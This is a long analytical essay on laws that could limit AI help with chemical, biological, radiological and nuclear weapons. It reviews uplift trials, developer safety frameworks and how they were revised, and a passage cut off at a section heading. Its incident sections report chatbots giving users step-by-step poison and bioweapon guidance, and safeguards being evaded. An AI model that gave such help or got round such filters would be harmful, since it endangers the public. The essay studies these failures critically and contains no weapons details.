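# Legal controls on AI help with dangerous weapons, and the case for binding rules over voluntary safeguards

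## Weapons help from language models, and the legal tools that could limit it

Large language models are programs that produce text, including code, in response to written requests. Most people use them through chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can explain scientific ideas, plan projects and troubleshoot failed procedures, and some of these abilities could help someone make a weapon capable of killing many people. AI companies adopted most of the existing precautions against this voluntarily. Legislatures, regulators and courts have begun to add legal duties, which vary widely in what they require and in the consequences for companies that ignore them.

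The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out the stages in which developers (the companies and groups that train models) build a model. They first gather and clean a very large body of text. In pre-training, software runs through that text and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn a request into an answer. Post-training refines the result, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Last, the developer builds the model into a product with filters, web search and user accounts. Nobody writes the model's knowledge of chemistry or biology in by hand, so even the developer has to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

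Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines them by what they can do and sets no computing-power threshold. Legislators often prefer such a threshold because computation is easy to measure, though it is only a proxy for the abilities that worry them. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on servers the developer controls.

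### What counts as help

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons by how they cause harm. Chemical weapons act through toxicity. Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins from them, to cause disease, death or contamination. Radiological devices cause harm through radiation without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons release energy from fission or fusion. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, counted only scenarios meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Several US laws and bills use the broader term "catastrophic risk", which covers mass casualties or very large property damage from listed causes, including CBRN assistance.

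Help towards such a weapon can come at any stage, from planning and buying supplies to production and delivery. Much of the underlying science is public, however, so a model that repeats an encyclopedia entry gives little extra help. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a dangerous task with the model than with the other sources open to them. Gupta and colleagues measure uplift for non-experts against a baseline of public tools such as a search engine, and they argue that a harmful-looking answer does not prove uplift. An investigator has to specify who the user is, what that user could find without the model, which weapons and stages are in scope, how experts will score the results, and how large a gap counts as uplift.

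In their own pre-release study, expert reviewers sometimes rated model-assisted plans as equivalent to expert instruction, yet the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. This distinction matters for law because a statute based on the quality of a model's answers could cover a model that a statute based on measured uplift would exempt. The answer-quality rule would be easier to apply, but it would also burden more models that add nothing to what a determined person could already find.

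Uplift also varies with the person. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, distinguish access to information from skill at the laboratory bench. A lone novice may get a clear explanation and still fail at the practical work, while an organised group can pool its members' skills to act on the same explanation. Uplift is hard to measure directly because a realistic experiment might breach national security law or a weapons treaty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Judging real uplift from those tasks involves guesswork, and so does any legal threshold that depends on it.

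### Four points of control

A developer or a government can intervene in the training data, the model's answers, the user's access, or the supply of physical materials.

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model does not acquire dangerous abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges this more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and expensive to do accurately on datasets as large as those now used. It can also make the model less useful to legitimate scientists. Chan and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training.

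In post-training, developers reward the model for refusing dangerous requests, and they use separate programs to screen its inputs and outputs. These defences have become harder to defeat but still sometimes fail. They also transfer badly to specialised biological models, which mostly process sequences and structures, because a genetic sequence doesn't state what the user intends to do with it.

Control over access depends on a company's relationship with its customers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its users are, reserve sensitive functions for vetted laboratories, log activity and close the account of someone who seems to be planning harm. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single exchange would show. It also reduces users' privacy somewhat, and a biologist working on a vaccine may look much like an attacker.

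Physical materials are the last point of control, and the only one that does not involve the model. Anyone building a weapon has to obtain the chemicals, the pathogen or the radioactive source, and suppliers can check orders. In biology the main checkpoint is DNA synthesis, which turns a digital design into made-to-order genetic material. Synthesis screening checks both the order and the customer, and it works the same way whichever model the buyer used, if any.

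Publishing a model's weights undoes many of these safeguards. The developer can no longer close users' accounts or apply the filters that run on its servers, users can remove the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Chan and colleagues call every model-level safeguard unenforceable after an open release. That is slightly too strong for data curation, because material the developer left out of training is also missing from downloaded copies unless someone adds it back. Rules aimed at developers of open-weight models therefore have to take effect before release. After release, rules aimed at suppliers of materials are more promising.

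### The legal instruments

Law can act on any of these points through eight main instruments. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest, though the order is loose because a large damages award can hurt a company more than an audit or a licence condition, and because treaties, unlike the other instruments, bind states.

| Instrument | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Obliges a developer to publish its safety plans or report incidents | Before and after harm |
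| Audit | Obliges a developer to let outsiders test its model or check its controls | Mostly before harm |
| Binding safety standard | Fixes precautions that a developer must take | Before harm |
| Licensing | Makes an activity, such as release, unlawful without prior official approval | Before harm |
| Emergency order | Lets an authority restrict or halt a particular model | When danger appears |
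| Liability | Makes a developer pay for harm | After harm, though the threat works earlier |
| Criminal ban | Punishes people for specified content or conduct | After the offence, which may precede any harm |
| International agreement | Commits states to impose rules at home | Depends on national law |

Disclosure rules have advanced furthest in the American states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a duty only to disclose leaves the developer to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

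*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the stronger measures that could apply to developers. Auditors might come from a non-profit such as METR, which tests AI models, or from a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Binding standards might require content filters, protection against theft, a way to shut the model down, or a fixed set of tests before release. Some researchers would go further and require a licence for any training run above a set amount of computation, much as aerospace and nuclear firms need official approval. That proposal uses computation as a proxy for a model's abilities, and more efficient training could produce a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

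Arguments about emergency orders centre on what should trigger them. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had given US lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A strict trigger protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also requires officials to establish the danger early, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

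The two main forms of liability are negligence, which makes a developer pay if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, which applies even if it was careful. Legislators can add other penalties. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. Criminal law may also apply directly to individuals. It can forbid conduct, such as trying to make a weapon, or content, such as instructions for making one, but a ban on content has to comply with constitutional protections for speech.

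The Chemical Weapons Convention is the usual treaty model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* attributes its strength to combining a ban with an organisation that monitors compliance, carries out inspections and coordinates investigations. The convention also covers chemicals and factories with ordinary civilian uses, which is its closest parallel to AI.

### Before harm and after it

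Lawyers call rules that apply before harm *ex ante* and rules that apply after it *ex post*. Curl and Rozenshtein find *ex ante* rules most valuable where harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a remedy. But these rules require someone to predict the harm, and a wrong prediction can burden many innocent uses of a general-purpose technology. *Ex post* rules let lawmakers and courts learn from events, but only after people have been harmed, and the victims must then seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive. Liability belongs partly to both groups, because courts impose it after harm but the prospect of a lawsuit can change what a company does beforehand.

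The case for prevention is about as strong for mass-casualty weapons as for any threat. The evidence is limited given the stakes, but a legislature that waits for proof may not get it until an attack occurs. Where possible, Curl and Rozenshtein prefer strengthening society's defences, such as through faster vaccine development, to restricting what models can do. Restrictions invite workarounds, concentrate power in whoever enforces them and can degrade useful abilities. They make an exception for nuclear weapons, against which they see no workable defence. The argument for restricting models therefore varies in strength across the four CBRN categories and is weakest where a good defence exists or could exist soon.

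People also disagree about whom to restrict. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, tends to place responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm with the least burden. When misuse is deliberate, that may be the user, who chose to do it. But a would-be attacker may be anonymous, abroad or indifferent to punishment, while a developer has a known address and assets. This difference explains much of the interest in placing duties on developers, even among people who blame only the attacker.

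### What makes a rule enforceable

An enforceable rule needs a defined duty, someone with the power and information to check compliance, and a consequence for breach. A company's promise to manage risk responsibly lacks a defined duty, because no outsider could say what would break it. Official backing does not solve this problem. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes a document that the White House and leading AI companies released together. The document is voluntary and a path towards self-regulation.

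Checking compliance is the harder part. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an official can easily see whether a company submitted a model for review, but can hardly see whether its internal practice matches its public commitments. Enforcing those commitments relies on whistleblowers, audits or investigations, and on an agency with enough money and expertise to use them. They also draw on research finding that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A competent inspectorate may therefore achieve more than a very large maximum fine. The industry is easier to watch because few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

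Most governments are not yet equipped for the task. The World Internet Conference assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that their institutions were generally better prepared than their technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Scientists as well as lawyers have called for enforcement. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences (2025)*, a review of AI in chemistry, concludes that effective governance requires binding mechanisms.

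### The test case

These instruments differ in how they would treat a developer that finds, before release, that its model gives novices serious help towards a mass-casualty weapon. The differences are in what the developer must do, who would know about the finding, and what happens if the developer does nothing.

The case is plausible. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. The Amazon study confirmed uplift in one category, and Gupta and colleagues report that the findings informed decisions about mitigation and deployment. Another company could run the same study without publishing the results or acting on them.

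The question "What must it do" separates instruments that require a safer model from those that require only a document. A rule might oblige the developer to delay release, add safeguards, notify an authority, or only follow a plan that it wrote itself. "Who would know" is often hard to answer because the discovery happens inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models, and outsiders see the least of models that a company uses only internally. The answer to "What follows" ranges from bad publicity to a fine, an order to stop, or a prosecution, though some instruments impose no consequence until people are hurt.

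If a developer's legal duties begin only when it finds dangerous uplift, it also has a reason not to look, and a careful company may face obligations that a careless one avoids. A duty to test removes the advantage of not looking, provided someone outside the company can judge whether the testing was serious. For an open-weight model, the testing and outside review have to happen before release, because no later order can recall published weights.

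## How much language models help with weapons tasks

A duty to test models or hold them back has drawbacks, and it is justified only if the models give real help to people who could use it. Researchers first looked for that help in written exercises. In a 2024 study, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least that large). In a study of 100 people, OpenAI compared those who had GPT-4 with those who did not. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild gain, which could also have been due to chance.

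Both results are now out of date. RAND's teams used models from the summer of 2023, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody yet knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do the laboratory work successfully.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to measure how much language models help novices with biology. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind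 and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed the three core tasks.

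Four of the 77 novices with models finished (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial gives no evidence that models helped novices finish, but the data are compatible with models cutting their chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Specialists had also misjudged the difficulty. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually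 good records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues give the forecast success rates as 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them.

The secondary measures suggest that models helped somewhat. On a basic cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The gap was wider, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was not registered in advance, so it deserves less weight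 than one that was, but its upper limit still indicates that a tenfold gain is very unlikely for these novices with these models.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed, since the organisers supplied a stocked laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and would have newer models.

### Answers on a screen

Language models have helped much more with written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the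 experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no language model.

Chance does not explain a gap of that size, but the multiplier makes the novices sound more capable than they were. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports scores of about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. The sample was also small for some tasks. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between the two conditions, while each of the other 47 typically did one coding task.

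The models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The measured uplift may therefore grow as people get better at using the models, even if the models themselves do not improve. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Why the results disagree

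Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these estimates directly, because the studies measure different things. Written tests measure whether people know the right answer, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when a culture is going wrong. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work.

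A lack of hands-on skill explains only part of the failure, however. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to re-examine a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 participants with models who reached this step, the original analysis counted 56 as getting it right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan going into their final attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent, which is about twice what the original count implied.

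The 29 may have been the abler participants, so 41 per cent is an upper limit. Still, bad advice from the models clearly caused some failures that readers had blamed on inexperience in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The team plausibly expects future trials to show more uplift, but only another laboratory trial could confirm this.

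The choice of participants also matters. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask sharper questions and can recognise a wrong answer. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the five worrying biology cases Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved scientists. Trials on novices cover the largest group of possible users, but they miss most of the people closest to being able to build a weapon.

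### What developers find in their own tests

Developers test newer models and users with more expertise, usually in much smaller studies. Anthropic applies two thresholds in its June 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies Claude Mythos 5. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

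Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes the CB-1 threshold, and treats the model as though it does. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Its evidence included a trial with five three-person teams, and another in which seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. The plans looked plausible on paper but had practical bottlenecks that the model could not resolve. A control group of three is too small for a precise estimate, so the conclusion depends heavily on expert judgement, and the final decision rests with Anthropic, which sells the model.

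Amazon commissioned a far larger study, described in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The outside firm Nemesys Insights ran it with nearly 800 participants. The firm placed the model below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold but found a meaningful gain in radiological planning, and Amazon responded with stronger filters and monitoring. The model could provide uplift and still pass under Amazon's own rule because it crosses the threshold only if it gives expert-level instruction, adds materially to public tools, and enables a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably.

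### What a threshold has to specify

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a framework that turns company wording of this kind into measurements. In chemistry and biology, for example, participants needed at least one college course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The researchers divided 527 people into three groups. One planned an attack with public tools, one planned with the model, and one planned without it and then revised the plan with its help on a second day. This design measures help in creating a plan separately from help in improving one. Experts then scored each plan four to six times without knowing which plans involved the model.

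Uplift counted as "material" only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant and at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Further tests covered the quality of the model's instruction, whether it gave practical guidance, and whether the plans' estimated chances of success exceeded benchmarks based on past attacks.

| Domain | Model help that experts rated expert-level or better | Material uplift | Success benchmarks |
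|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | Partly exceeded |
| Biological | 19% | No | Not exceeded |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Exceeded |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | Not exceeded |

Amazon then retrained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters. In a repeat of the study, the model fell below the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the success scores are expert guesses.

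By these figures, a statute triggered by material uplift could have covered this model in only one of the four domains. A statute triggered by "expert-level assistance", a phrase in California's definition of catastrophic risk, could have covered it in all four. The cut-offs depend partly on judgement. Gupta and colleagues settled some of them in discussion with experts and expect to recalibrate them as models improve.

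Legislators who set a threshold must also decide who bears the risk of an inconclusive study. If a developer must act only on statistically significant uplift, it can pass most easily by running a small trial, because small trials rarely find anything significant. Legislators could instead require the developer to show that uplift is probably below a fixed limit. Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant uplift, but it would fail if the limit were a doubling of success, because its interval runs up to 2.62. Requiring this proof would make testing more expensive, and it would give developers a reason to run trials large enough to be informative.

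The law must also specify which version of the model to test. Anthropic ran its human trials on a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, which shows what the model can do if its safeguards fail. This is the only sensible version to test for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals.

### Whether the danger is real

An early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional sets out much of the sceptics' case. It argues that models learn from the internet, so they should add little to what is already available there. Making a biological weapon also takes specialised equipment, long experimentation and practical know-how, and anyone who has all of these probably does not need a chatbot. The essay would regulate DNA synthesis, cloud laboratories and equipment exports instead of software, which it says spreads too easily to control. This view still has support.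 *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient.

Sceptics can also point out that mass-casualty attacks with these weapons are very rare. This may be mainly because few people want to commit one, in which case spreading technical knowledge more widely changes little. But if attacks are rare because willing people lack the skill, spreading that knowledge could change a great deal. There have been too few attacks to determine statistically which explanation is right.

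Newer evidence weakens the claim that models only repeat what is on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a Claude model that designed new proteins, which experiments then validated, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that carry out some biological design work themselves. The evidence does less to weaken the argument about materials. Hong and colleagues' trial did not include acquiring them, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

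The dispute over tacit skill, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down, is more evenly balanced. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers abilities that vary widely in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. But about 94 per cent of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks in a stocked laboratory. Inexperience was a serious barrier for them, although better advice would probably have lowered it.

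The other reply to the sceptics is that a small chance of enormous harm can matter more than a large chance of minor harm. If, for illustration, the yearly chance of an attack killing a million people were one in 10,000, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, and raising the chance by two fifths would add 40. The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows the starting probability, and a multiplier from laboratory tasks does not carry over to completed attacks. The argument works well for precautions that cost little, but for very expensive ones the result depends almost entirely on the starting probability, which is a guess.

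### What the evidence can support in law

The evidence is strong enough to justify a duty to test frontier models for CBRN uplift and to have outsiders check the work. Results differ so much between domains, users and models that a developer cannot safely infer them from a general benchmark or an older model. There is also a good case for requiring developers to fix specific uplift before release and then test again. This is practical, since Amazon did it for radiological planning.

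The choice is harder when a developer cannot rule out serious help, as with Mythos 5 and the CB-1 threshold. If a law requires laboratory proof before it applies, it will always cover an older generation of models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after newer models had appeared. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a researcher who worked on the trial proposes new trials every six months and urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Because the harm would be irreversible, it is reasonable to require safeguards despite this uncertainty, provided developers may relax them when better evidence shows they are unnecessary.

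The trials do not support a general ban on capable models, or a licensing scheme justified only by the claim that chatbots already enable novices to build biological weapons. They also do not support writing a number such as 4.16 into a statute, because it was measured with mid-2025 models on a particular set of computer tasks. The trials would be weak evidence in a lawsuit over an actual attack, because an average gain across many volunteers cannot show that one attacker would have failed without the model. A court would need that attacker's chat records and a credible account of what they could have found elsewhere.

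## Safeguards that companies adopt by choice, and the case for making them binding

The largest developers describe their precautions against weapons misuse in safety frameworks, published documents that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the steps they will take if they find them. Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. No US law required either company to write one, and both have since changed their commitments.

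### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two weapons thresholds, which correspond to the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds that Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos 5. The lower threshold concerns help with known weapons. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Once a model reaches that one, Anthropic would extend the same protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

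Anthropic prints a stricter recommendation for the whole industry beside each plan. At the lower threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it writes of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A developer could therefore follow the policy fully and still release a model with the usual protections, even after finding that the model gives novices serious help and failing to show that its safeguards were strong enough.

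The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons together. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model counts as "High" in this category if it gives novices meaningful help towards known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then has to add security controls, and safeguards against misuse if it releases the model to the public. The fixed date makes the test stricter, because if developers compared each new model with whatever is available today, including last year's chatbots, every model could seem like only a small improvement. Anthropic gives a similar baseline, the best models of 2023, for its higher threshold.

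Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's thresholds include radiological or nuclear weapons, so the radiological uplift that Amazon found in its own model would not have crossed a weapons threshold at either company. OpenAI says it tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability makes sense for a testing programme, but it can exclude a danger just because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

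### How the promises changed

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Other developers made a similar promise in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level.

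In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) read the Seoul pledge as covering explosives as well as CBRN weapons. They think the companies acted partly from genuine concern and partly from fear of legal liability. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, and by February 2026 Hersman and Nelson saw major developers backtracking on their safety promises.

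Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of them. These bear most directly on weapons or on outside scrutiny:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic commits to pause if its safeguards are inadequate for the next capability level |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | The interval between full evaluations grows from three months to six |
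| March 2025 | 2.1 | A new threshold covers help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The main security standard no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic drops the pause commitment and introduces public goals and risk reports |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | The company's oversight trust gains power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
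| May 2026 | 3.3 | Anthropic revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic also changed how it describes its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) begins by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, the company introduced the new version as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor with a comparable model can show strong safety measures. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic ties to automating AI research. A model that helped novices make a chemical weapon would not trigger either promise unless it also met that definition.

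Since April 2025, OpenAI has similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies keep the promises still in force. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its own compliance, which reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, run tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and designed the tests in one domain without the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then lengthened the interval between evaluations and relaxed the margin. The review was candid and the lapses look minor, but Anthropic itself decided how serious they were and how to change the rules it had broken.

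### What users asked for and received

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal gave outsiders a view of the safeguards in daily use, reporting that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Some of them received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) describes one user who got detailed guidance on a poison and then said they wanted to kill their parents.

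OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and no US law required it to. This is the most important point for legislators, because when a user asks for a poison and then talks of killing someone, it is a police matter whether or not the instructions work. A student who can follow a guide on paper may still fail in practice, as most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did, and the guide may contain nothing that a library doesn't.

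The Journal's account also covers OpenAI's risk rating for GPT-5. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, it treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Decoder reports that the company lowered the rating that autumn, after employees kept finding problematic answers. No US law required OpenAI to justify the change to anyone outside the company, though a company can have good reasons for lowering a precautionary rating, such as better tests.

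Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, covers five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could have supported weapons development. The safeguards performed very differently across these cases. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to study, at a military institute, how to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. In another case, a researcher planning experiments on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical.

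The other three researchers got further. One used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The other two worked on venoms and toxins with little interference. Anthropic says it designed the classifier this way because it is meant to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices. These users were experts working on new compounds with medical uses. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

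Enforcement against the chikungunya group only partly worked. The group had reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its products. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other developers and government authorities. But the platform's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models, and Claude later gave editorial help on the same research.

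None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. A review of 30 days of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the scientists may have hidden their identities just to get access to the best tools for their careers. He also noted that the US military funds research on infectious diseases.

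Anthropic had commercial reasons to appear responsible. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public and one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier over concerns that AI developers were acting irresponsibly. Still, a pure advertisement would probably have left out the platform's return and the hour with Opus 5.

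### How far refusals differ

One company's disclosures do not show how its safeguards compare with those of other developers. In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 100 compounds that official and scientific sources flag as risky, and on 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in toxicity tests. In one task, they asked each model for help making, preparing or obtaining the compound. People then labelled the answers, counting substantive partial help as help.

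The models gave substantive help in 74.8 per cent of cases for the risky compounds and 90.5 per cent for the reference compounds. The average hides very large differences between developers:

| Models | Requests about risky compounds that received substantive help |
|---|---|
| Claude family | 94–100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% |
| DeepSeek family | 87–94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% |
| Two Gemini models | 10–15% |

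Whether a model recognised a compound as regulated made little difference to whether it helped. Models helped in 73.2 per cent of cases when they had mentioned in a separate exchange that the compound was regulated, and in 77.8 per cent when they had not, a gap that chance could easily explain.

Weapons agents make up little of the database that Shao and colleagues built, since 88.5 per cent of its compounds are medicines and psychoactive drugs. The figures for Claude are therefore not evidence that it helps people make nerve agents, which is help that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block. The low figures for Gemini do not prove that its models are cautious in general, because the same models complied with at least 95 per cent of requests in another of the tasks. The comparison does show that developers draw the line for hazardous chemicals in very different places. Anthropic has one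 of the most detailed frameworks in the industry, yet its models were among the most helpful here, so a detailed framework is a poor guide to how a model treats dangers that the framework does not cover.

### Competition and the freedom to rewrite

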